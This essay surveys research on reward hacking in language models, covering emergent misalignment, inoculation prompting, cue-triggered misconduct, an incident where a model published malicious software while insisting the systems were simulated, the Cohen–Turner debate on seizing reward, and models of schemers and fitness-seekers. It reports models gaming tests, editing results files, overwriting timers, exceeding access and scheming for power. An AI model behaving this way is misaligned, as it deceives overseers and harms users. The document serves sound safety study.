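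The researchers also noticed that with a higher drift penalty, models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat anyway. These models tended to be less misaligned on the other tests. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the shortcut as a reflex, without any reasoning about cheating that could affect other behaviour. This fits a later test by a commenter, who deleted all the reasoning from one of the published models' responses and found that it still cheated in 20 out of 20 samples.

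### Learning to cheat from honest answers

This kind of spread can also happen without reinforcement learning. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and the models became misaligned more broadly. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. A control set of very similar examples without the cheating didn't produce it, so the format of the examples can't be the cause.

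Removing every cheat from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, checking many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model to imitate these examples with the instruction to cheat removed.

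The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though every example it had imitated ended in an honest answer. Cheating fell when the researchers left the instruction in place during training.

The likely reason is the model's written reasoning, which it also learned to imitate. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one, it noted that the tests broke the usual rules about dates and that it would need special cases to pass them, but still wrote a correct function. The same could happen to the coding agent with the date repairs, because a high reward for a thorough repair also reinforces any thoughts of cheating that came before it in the same output.

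Another possible explanation is that the examples carried a hidden signature of the model that wrote them. This can't fully explain the result, because the same examples also raised cheating in GPT-4o. They lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, but still left it higher than the same training did with the instruction in place. Azarbal and colleagues didn't train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct check. They think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why today's leading models cheat, since it depended on swapping the instructions between writing the examples and training on them.

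### What kind of agent would do this?

A copied habit is enough to explain the goblins, and a copied way of thinking may explain the results from honest answers. But copying doesn't easily explain why a model that learned to cheat on programming problems would frame a colleague for fraud, since nothing in those problems resembles it. The leading explanation is that training also teaches the model what kind of agent it is. A language model is trained on text about many kinds of people and machines, and it can write as any of them. If training repeatedly makes it cheat, it becomes more likely to write as a character who cheats, and such characters also lie and blackmail. Golechha and colleagues describe this as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

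The idea resembles an inference about character. Suppose that the model starts out as a conscientious engineer with probability 0.95 and as an unscrupulous one with probability 0.05. The conscientious engineer cheats on 1% of tasks and the unscrupulous one on 50%. After one instance of cheating, the probability of the unscrupulous engineer is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.72$$

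Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but we can use the example to make a prediction. If the instructions had allowed cheating, and both engineers would then cheat half the time, the same behaviour would not be evidence about character, and the probability would stay at 0.05.

In an early experiment that fits the prediction, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes. The models became broadly misaligned when users in the training examples had asked for ordinary code, but still behaved well on standard questions when users had asked for insecure code to teach a class. If models only copied habits, the same code should have had the same effect in both cases.

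Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the explanation another way. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 invented documents stating that AI systems that cheat to earn reward tend to judge actions by their consequences. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to cheat on coding tasks. After both stages, the model appealed to consequences far more often when asked about moral dilemmas. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had much effect. The coding tasks contained no moral dilemmas, so learning to cheat must have brought out a trait that the model had come to associate with cheating.

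Other results are harder to fit with this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that models also became misaligned after training on unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model perceives malice in such answers, but any push away from the usual assistant character may make bad behaviour more likely. The number of flaws a model can exploit may also matter. The UK researchers used only three in their testing software, and a model can memorise three tricks. They propose that a wider variety of flaws would force it to learn a more general tendency to cheat, with wider effects, but they haven't tested this.

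### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting is a remedy suggested by the inference about character. Developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, then leave out that instruction when people use the model. The method is also a useful experiment, because it keeps the rewarded behaviour the same and changes only what that behaviour implies about the model's character.

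Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would learn both habits, but when the training instructions included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often in capitals. They also added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the examples of cheating from *School of Reward Hacks*, and misalignment fell sharply in all three.

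Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising. When a model learns by imitation, the push to raise a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.1, so there is much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. The same reasoning applies whether the examples teach the model to write in Spanish or to act maliciously. Inoculation would therefore also work if models were learning unrelated habits, so its success is only weak evidence that they infer a character.

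*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found a similar pattern in four settings. In one, a small Qwen model was trained on code that passed a visible test by returning a fixed value. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. In most settings, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But in the Qwen experiment, none of the instructions had made the original model cheat, and they still reduced cheating after training. This fits poorly with the explanation based on surprise, although an instruction can make cheating more likely without making it common enough to see.

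Small changes in wording can have a large effect. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at preventing a model from flattering users.

These experiments all used imitation, and results from reinforcement learning are more divided. MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation was their most reliable remedy. But when the UK researchers tried six variants of the instructions with Olmo 7B, models trained with permission to cheat behaved worst on the monitoring and colleague tests. The researchers ran each variant only once. They also used a drift penalty, which they later found tends to reduce misalignment, so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent.

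Jose and Stastny ran a stronger experiment, with five runs for each condition. They used 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating. Without permission to cheat, Llama learned to cheat on nearly every problem and became more misaligned on a set of ten measures. With permission, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

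The researchers then tried to give the model permission to cheat in advance, by training it on 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in training. The model seemed convinced, as it spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debate, and approved of its own cheats. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without the documents.

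Because the documents about moral reasoning had worked, Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can create a new association more easily than it can break an old one. The model had probably learned to link cheating with bad character from much more text, and the documents may have strengthened the link by mentioning cheating so often. Some of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model worse on the monitoring test. Even so, what a model said about cheating was a poor guide to how it would behave after learning to cheat.

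### Misconduct that waits for a cue

A model can also pass the usual tests because they don't resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

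Inoculation has the same problem. One dataset mixed thousands of ordinary examples with 90 innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Models trained on it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those facts. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without the instruction, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but with it they did so nearly every time. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the claim in many cases. The models had apparently learned to respond to the words of the instruction more than to its meaning.

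Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, which may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written to trivia questions. When they repeated the training instruction word for word, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar instructions, or opposite ones, no longer had any effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a later variant that marks the bad behaviour with an invented word, but cues containing that word still raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. The presence of a grader may be another such cue, as it seemed to be for a Claude model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026).

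These results complicate the idea that a model trained on bad actions learns "I am a bad model". A model that behaves well until someone mentions a class has learned something narrower, perhaps a different character for each kind of situation. The goblins, by contrast, spread from one personality to all of them. So far, nobody can reliably predict how far a behaviour will spread from a reward and its accompanying instructions.

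### A search that found no single cause

Developers can also start from bad behaviour and look for the reward behind it, but they don't always find it. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the session, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

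Anthropic looked for the source of this behaviour in the training of Mythos 5 and other models, using a classifier to flag sessions in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the classifier flagged 3.4% of sessions early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% near the end. In 42.1% of the flagged sessions, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation, and in only 0.5% it argued that the situation wasn't real.

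If the rewards had generally favoured biased reasoning, it should have become more common during training, as the goblins did. It didn't, which is reasonable evidence against a simple cause but doesn't rule one out. Some tasks could have rewarded the behaviour while others suppressed it, and the classifier found only mild cases, which may have little to do with the severe one.

A more specific possible source was a group of tasks in which models operated simulated websites. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution, and Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or used a colleague's credit card on the grounds that nothing was real, which was correct because the websites were simulated. The rate of such behaviour in these tasks fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% near the end. Anthropic suggests that because so many training tasks are simulations, its models may assume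 they are in one whenever they are unsure. This assumption would fit the training situations but fail outside them, much like the goal of running to the right in CoinRun.

Anthropic had more success finding something that reduced the behaviour. It had built alignment environments, which are training tasks meant to teach a model where to stop. In one kind, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns reward only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them and now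 considers that a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic went back to a snapshot from midway through the reinforcement learning and continued training with a larger set of alignment environments. It scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 1 the best, in twelve simulated scenarios:

| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Snapshot midway through training | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
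| Snapshot trained further with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

The extra environments roughly doubled the improvement. Some of the difference could be chance, since the comparison involves only one training run of each kind. Even if the environments helped, that wouldn't show what caused the original problem. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, average 1.7 and 1.6 on the same scenarios. Anthropic wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained them, so the improvement probably spread from training aimed at something else.

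## The argument over whether trained systems come to want reward

In many of its flagged sessions, Mythos 5 broke a rule because the tests wouldn't check for it. A model that does this is thinking about its grader, but it doesn't necessarily want reward. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning tends to make models want reward, and two works from 2022 set out the main positions. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable system would try to take control of its own reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems usually don't want reward.

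### The magic box

Cohen explains the first argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and an agent receives the result as its reward. The box removes the risk of measuring the wrong thing, but the agent still has to learn from experience which actions raise its reward.

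Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. The distal hypothesis is that its reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that its reward is the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will adopt the proximal hypothesis. It can then earn full reward by controlling what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

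If people noticed, they would switch the agent off, so an agent that cares about the long run would need enough power to stop them. It would also always have a use for more resources. For example, a defence against comets might raise its chance of permanent full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity probably couldn't survive deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

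The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen acknowledges exceptions to most of them:

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that fixed habits can handle |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out | Agents designed to violate this, one of which Cohen has built in theory |
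| 3. It doesn't start with a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis | Chess and other closed games |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about reward received before the door opens |
| 6. An advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest it can win | Agents not much more capable than the people opposing them |

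A calculation for the coding agent shows how the first four work together. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that its reward is simply the number in a results file, which it could edit. A test would cost it 1 point. If the hypothesis is right, editing the file would bring in an extra 0.2 points per task. With $N$ tasks to go, the test is worthwhile if

$$0.01 \times 0.2 \times N > 1$$

which means more than 500 tasks. If the agent instead gives the hypothesis a chance of one in a billion, it would need more than 5 billion tasks. And if the developers would shut down an agent they caught editing the file, the possible cost includes all its future reward, which is why the argument also needs the last two assumptions.

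The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than "a computer on Earth is simulating this game, and I get reward when it reports a win". Cohen accepts that a rational chess program would never test the second hypothesis. But an agent that must understand computers and cameras to do its work already has most of the concepts it needs to form that hypothesis. This is true of a coding agent, which routinely works with test programs and results files.

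Designers might try to rule out the proximal hypothesis by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that its reward is the number the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the distal one does. Cohen thinks many such complications might eventually make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis, and would like other researchers to investigate this.

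### Turner's argument

Turner, who later worked on the experiment in which models learned to cheat from honest answers, starts from what reward does to a network. His argument has five steps:

1. Reward changes the network's weights, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations are about the task.
3. Strengthening them doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward, or turn such thoughts into a desire.
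4. A system that never tries to seize its reward never gets reinforcement for doing so.
5. By the time it understands reward well enough to try, it has other aims, which give it a reason not to.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins as it works, so each press strengthens tendencies such as grabbing rubbish when it sees some. Later, the robot learns that the button changes the robot's weights. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy up. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, much as a person who cares about their family has a reason to avoid an addictive drug.

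The fifth step is weaker than it looks. A robot that wants to keep its present aims might seize the button to stop anyone else from changing them, without wanting reward for its own sake. The people it took the button from might still have reason to worry.

Turner expected capable systems to develop some weaker desires for reward, as some people have for pleasure, but thought reward would rarely be their main motive. Even that may understate how much they could come to want reward. An agent that often pursues reward as a means might come to pursue it as an end, as the agent that kept collecting useless keys seemed to do with keys.

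### Pizza without reward, or reward without pizza

To make the disagreement testable, Turner defines a reward optimiser by its choices. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward in the brain. If they were a reward optimiser, they would reliably prefer getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. Under this definition, a system doesn't have to represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it.

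For the coding agent, the test needs three options, because passing tests is different from both fixing the program and receiving a score:

| Outcome | Code works | Tests pass | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs the program, but a faulty test fails | Yes | No | 0 |
| It writes special cases for the tests, but the score is lost | No | Yes | 0 |
| It repairs nothing and edits the record | No | No | 1 |

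If the agent understands all three outcomes, one that wants working code will choose the first, one that wants to pass tests will choose the second, and a reward optimiser will choose the third.

The test shows what an agent chooses but not why. One agent might edit the record because it wants a high score, and another because it expects a low score to make its developers retrain it. Under Turner's definition, both are reward optimisers if they reliably make this choice, although his original claim was about wanting reward for its own sake.

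### Whether high reward requires trying

Cohen, who discussed Turner's essay on the Hear This Idea podcast, finds it hard to believe that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as completing the task. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main aim.

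Cohen gives two replies. First, evolution is a slow and crude optimiser, while future training methods will much more quickly discard policies that miss out on reward. Second, evolution can select only on what has already happened, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have shaped how people respond to them. A training program with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks before they existed, test policies against them, and correct any that failed to exploit them.

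These replies show why the comparison with evolution might fail for future systems, but not that it already has. The comparison establishes only that selection for something needn't create a desire for it, not how often it does. Cohen's case is strongest for agents that must keep working out what earns reward in unfamiliar situations, where old habits won't be enough.

### A learner inside the policy

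The first step of Turner's argument is about changes to the weights, but some networks can also learn while their weights stay fixed. Suppose a network plays a game with two levers. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and now and then they swap without warning. The network's input includes its past wins and losses. If it is 99% confident that the left lever is the better one, and then loses $n$ times in a row, the odds in favour of the left lever should become

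$$99 \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^n$$

ignoring the small chance of a swap in the meantime. After three losses, the odds are still about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the left lever. After four, they are about 2.6 to 1 against it, so the network should switch. Networks with memory do learn to switch like this after a few losses, with no further training. A network that can't see its past rewards keeps pulling the left lever until training resumes and slowly changes its weights.

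An ordinary policy gradient can therefore produce a policy that tracks reward and acts to get more of it. Cohen gives a similar example of an agent that must play a series of new video games. To do well, the agent must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then try to interfere with that observation.

One limit of this objection is that it applies only if the policy observes its reward, or something that stands in for it. Many language models see only stand-ins, such as test results and messages from users. Cohen suggests that a chatbot might come to pursue praise such as "perfect, that's great", and consider any way of making its microphone pick up those words. The chatbot would then want a sign of reward, which could differ from the reward itself.

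Second, the switching doesn't reveal how the network chooses a lever. It might estimate the odds and choose the lever with the higher expected reward, or it might follow a fixed rule to switch after four losses. Both methods produce the same behavior in this game, but only a system that predicts the results of new actions could work out that it might do better by opening the machine.

### Planning systems and people

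Turner limited his argument mainly to policy-gradient methods in which the system doesn't plan with a model of its environment. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, does plan this way. It searches through future moves for those with the best predicted chance of winning, and it was rewarded for winning in training, so it is natural to say that such a program optimises for reward.

However, this isn't enough for Cohen's conclusion. AlphaZero predicts reward from board positions, and its model doesn't include the computer that records the reward, so it can't plan to alter that record. A program that planned equally well with a model of its own grader might behave very differently. Cohen's conclusion therefore depends on what a system's model includes as well as whether the system plans. Capable agents probably do need some model of their surroundings, since any agent that reliably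 achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must, provably, have learned one. But an agent can have an excellent model of a software project without having a model of the process that scores its work.

Some textbook theorems guarantee that certain methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but we can infer little from them about what real training produces. Turner objects that these guarantees would also imply that a learner becomes a drug addict. If a drug on the other side of the world brought enormous reward, a fully converged learner would travel there to take it. Theorems for agents that learn from experience usually require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

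People are a harder case for both sides. They plan with detailed models of the world and learn from something like reward, yet many say they would refuse a machine that would give them a lifetime of perfect but simulated experiences. Some give up their lives for others. Turner takes this as evidence that learners come to value the things that brought them reward, such as their friends. One reply is that people do pursue reward but do it badly. On this view, the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid and painful that it outweighs years of pleasure, and a more rational planner would add up the rewards correctly and enter the machine.

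That reply is difficult to test, since any sacrifice can count as a mistake in adding up rewards. Many careful, intelligent people also knowingly put something else ahead of their own pleasure, and nobody has shown that pleasure is the human equivalent of a training reward. The human case makes it plausible that a capable planner can have other aims, but it is weak evidence about systems trained so differently.

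### What a system tries during training

The fourth step of Turner's argument depends on how often a system tries to seize its reward. If the coding agent edits the results file in one attempt out of a million, there is about a 90% chance that it will never do so in 100,000 training attempts. If it never does, training has nothing to reinforce, however large the reward would have been. If it edits the file in one attempt out of a thousand, it will do so about 100 times, and a big reward could quickly make the behavior common.

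In 2022, Turner assumed that a system would learn its main aims before it learned anything about reward. That is plausible for a robot that starts with random weights, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, flawed graders and AI systems that exploit them before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore think of editing a results file without first doing so by accident. Turner has since withdrawn this part of his argument, because reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model may already have.

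*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems mostly found exploits by chance, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose a misaligned action to score well. This is evidence that models now explore in a more informed way, but not yet evidence about what they ultimately want.

Varied training may also favour reasoning about reward. Working out what the grader will accept could help on every task, while a habit that helps with date formats is reinforced only on tasks that involve dates. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, explores this with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can prevail even if it starts very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant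 factor.

The result depends on whether learning to think about the grader in one task carries over to others. Turner noted in his original essay that broad training might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, but that it selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. "Work out what the user needs" is as general as "work out what the grader will accept". The breadth of training therefore helps explain why a general motive might beat a collection of narrow habits, but not which of these two general motives would form.

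### Researchers who choose the methods

Researchers who design training aim for high reward, even if the systems they train do not. They compare methods by the scores of the resulting policies and keep the methods whose policies score highest. Over the years, this selection might lead to methods that produce reward optimisers, even if today's methods don't. On this view, an argument about how one algorithm updates its weights is incomplete because it leaves out how researchers choose the algorithm.

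Turner doubted that this pressure was strong enough to produce policies that care about reward. Researchers also want methods that are cheap, need little data, and work in many domains. An agent that earned a perfect score by editing its results file would be useless to them, so they would normally treat the editing as a fault and change the setup. But they can reject only the behaviour they notice, so choosing methods by score could still favour agents that want reward and pursue it in ways that look like good work.

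### The dispute over flawed tests

By 2025, language models were exploiting faulty tests so often that many people thought Turner had been wrong. In December of that year, he replied that they were confusing two kinds of behaviour. In what he calls specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, such as writing the expected answers into the code. In reward optimisation, it acts to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. His essay had been about reward optimisation, while nearly all the reported cases were specification gaming.

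The distinction is sound, but it makes these cases weak evidence for either side. An agent that wants to pass tests and an agent that wants reward would both write special cases for the ten dates. If the two are equally likely to do it, seeing it shouldn't change anyone's view of which one they have.

A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily show whether it wants reward. Turner gives four possible readings of a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do this". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a way of talking about AI from its training text. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

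As evidence for his view, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic led a model through increasingly serious kinds of cheating, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong, general desire for reward in that model. It is weaker evidence about models trained since then, or about models that might pursue reward without tampering.

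Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already understand reward, and he thinks it would be easy to make one prioritise it deliberately, perhaps just by telling it to. He also worries that models have read so many stories about clever AI systems chasing reward that they may come to see themselves that way. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and it could not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so.

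A middle position is that some models may strongly want to "solve the task", but understand the task as something closer to what the grader checks than to what the user meant. Such a model might tamper with test code but have no interest in changing a stored reward. It would pass Turner's test and still cause many of the problems that people feared from reward optimisers. Causal accounts of which motives training selects therefore cover goals closely related to reward as well as reward itself.

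### Where the reward function begins

In one reported case, a model had to make a function run faster. It overwrote the timer so that the measured time was always zero. Whether this was specification gaming or tampering with the reward depends on where the reward function begins. The score comes from a chain of events:

1. The program runs for some length of time.
2. A timer produces a reading.
3. The reward function converts the reading into a score.
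4. The computer stores the score.
5. The training program uses the score to change the weights.

The same line of code can be described in two ways, depending on what counts as the reward function. If the reward function starts at the third step, the timer is only an input, like the camera in front of the magic box, and the model has fed false information to a function that still works as designed. If the timer is part of the reward function, the model has altered the function itself.

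Turner's criteria don't fully settle the case. They exclude merely finding an unintended way to complete the task but include deceiving the process that assigns reward, which a false timer arguably does. The boundary hardly matters for Cohen's argument, because an agent has a reason to control whatever it learns its reward depends on, whether that is the timer or the stored score. Researchers could test the agent's motive separately by letting it choose between a false timer reading that doesn't affect the score and a high score with an honest reading.

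### Words, algorithms and facts

Some of the disagreement is about words. Reward is clearly the training algorithm's target, but the trained policy may have a different one. "The agent's target" can mean either, so people who use the phrase differently can disagree without disputing any fact. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the two targets in 2019, and some of them thought Turner was largely restating their point. Turner goes further and objects to calling reward an objective at all. For example, game designers may reward a character for collecting gold without valuing gold themselves.

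The reward hypothesis has a similar ambiguity, because Bowling and colleagues apply their theorem both to an agent's own desires and to its designer's goals. A proof that some reward expresses a designer's goal therefore doesn't show that an agent trained on that reward will share the goal. Cohen points out that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" can describe the same program. He prefers the first description because it reminds designers how strongly biased the program must be to never consider other sources of reward.

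Other disagreements are about algorithms, and the two sides often have different systems in mind. Turner began with policies that learn habits from a policy gradient, while Cohen is concerned with agents that see their reward, model its causes and plan far ahead. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent has no reason to seize power. Even so, if an agent cares only about the reward it gets within an hour, its designers would have to protect the clock, because the agent might break it so that the hour never ends.

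How often training produces each motive in large language models remains an empirical question. Højmark and colleagues measure whether beliefs about the grader change a model's behaviour. It is harder to tell whether a model wants reward as an end or as a means. Asking the model may not settle this, even in tests that encourage honesty. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about the real purpose of the test, including what the researchers wanted it to think they wanted. Its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

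## Which motivations training selects for

Wanting reward is only one motivation that training could select for. A coding agent might also want to write working software, to pass tests, or to remain in use long enough to carry out some plan of its own. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare these motivations. It starts from the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside the network led to a rewarded action. A motivation therefore gains or loses influence over the agent's later actions depending on how well the behaviour it leads to scores.

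An agent can have many motivations at once, and some may be as narrow as wanting every opening bracket to have a closing one. Mallen and Shlegeris measure a motivation's influence by how much the agent's actions would change without it. Any behaviour fits some list of narrow motivations, so describing an agent this way is only predictive when combined with an estimate of how much reward each motivation would earn.

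### From actions to influence

Suppose the coding agent's reward is the share of tests passed plus a reward model's quality score, with no length penalty. Mallen and Shlegeris draw the training of such an agent as a graph of causes and effects. In words, it runs roughly like this:

1. The agent's actions produce some code.
2. The code passes some share of the tests and gets a score from the reward model.
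3. These two numbers add up to the reward.
4. The reward strengthens or weakens the motivations behind the actions.
5. The motivations that end up strong guide the agent after its release.
6. The agent's behaviour after release has further effects, such as better software or more power for the agent.

Each motivation's place on the graph depends on what it aims at. A fitness-seeker wants influence after release for its own sake, or wants a close cause of that influence, such as reward. A schemer wants something further that the influence would bring about, and tries to do well in training because it needs the influence to get there. A kludge is a bundle of motivations aimed at things near the start of the graph, such as passing tests and writing tidy comments.

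All three can earn the maximum. Suppose one task in ten has a faulty test among its ten tests, and the reward model gives an extra 0.1 to code whose comments confidently call it complete. If the agents are equally capable, their rewards might be:

| What the agent wants | All tests sound | One faulty test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code and honest comments (intended) | 1.0 + 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.8 | 1.79 |
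| High reward (fitness-seeker) | 1.0 + 0.9 | 1.0 + 0.9 | 1.90 |
| Long-term power (schemer) | 1.0 + 0.9 | 1.0 + 0.9 | 1.90 |
| Passing tests and sounding confident (kludge) | 1.0 + 0.9 | 1.0 + 0.9 | 1.90 |

The last three agents submit the same code, so they get the same reward. The intended agent loses points only because the grader is flawed. If the tests were sound and confident comments didn't affect the reward model's score, it would score the same as the others.

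After release, a schemer would look for ways to gain lasting power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A kludge might carry on much as it did in training. A fitness-seeker's behaviour depends on what it wants, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several varieties. One wants reward for the whole task, another wants each action to receive as much reward as possible, and a third wants developers to deploy it, even if that means giving up reward.

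Training strengthens some motivations only if the agent lacks certain options. Suppose the training program writes each reward to a log file that has no effect on the weights, and an agent wants a high number in that file. If the agent can't edit the file, its best strategy is to earn real reward, so training strengthens the motivation. An agent that can edit the file may do that and neglect the task, in which case training weakens the motivation.

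The intended motivation could survive training even if it earns a lower score on its own. A few weak unintended drives could make up the missing points while the intended one guides most of the agent's behaviour. Training might also change what the agent believes instead of what it wants. An agent that loses points when its program rejects 30 February could conclude that its developers wanted the program to accept that date. It would still want to do what they intended, and unlike an agent that wants reward, it would stop accepting the date if they convinced it that they wanted the date rejected.

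### The starting model, simplicity and speed

When several motivations earn about the same reward, other influences decide among them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which the final probability depends on both the starting probability and the evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose each round of training multiplies a motivation's influence by $e^R$, where $R$ is its average reward. The relative influence of motivations A and B after $n$ rounds is then

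$$\frac{w_A(n)}{w_B(n)} = \frac{w_A(0)}{w_B(0)}\; e^{\,n(R_A - R_B)}$$

In this example, the intended motivation has an average of 1.79 and reward-seeking has an average of 1.90. If the intended motivation starts with 1,000 times as much influence as reward-seeking, it still has about 37 times as much after 30 rounds. The two are level after about 63 rounds, and after 100 rounds reward-seeking has about 60 times as much influence as the intended motivation.

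The starting model can therefore matter a great deal if training is short. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting some exploits that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. A written description of the intended character may also give the intended motivation an early advantage. The objection is that this advantage shrinks the longer developers train, as it does in the formula.

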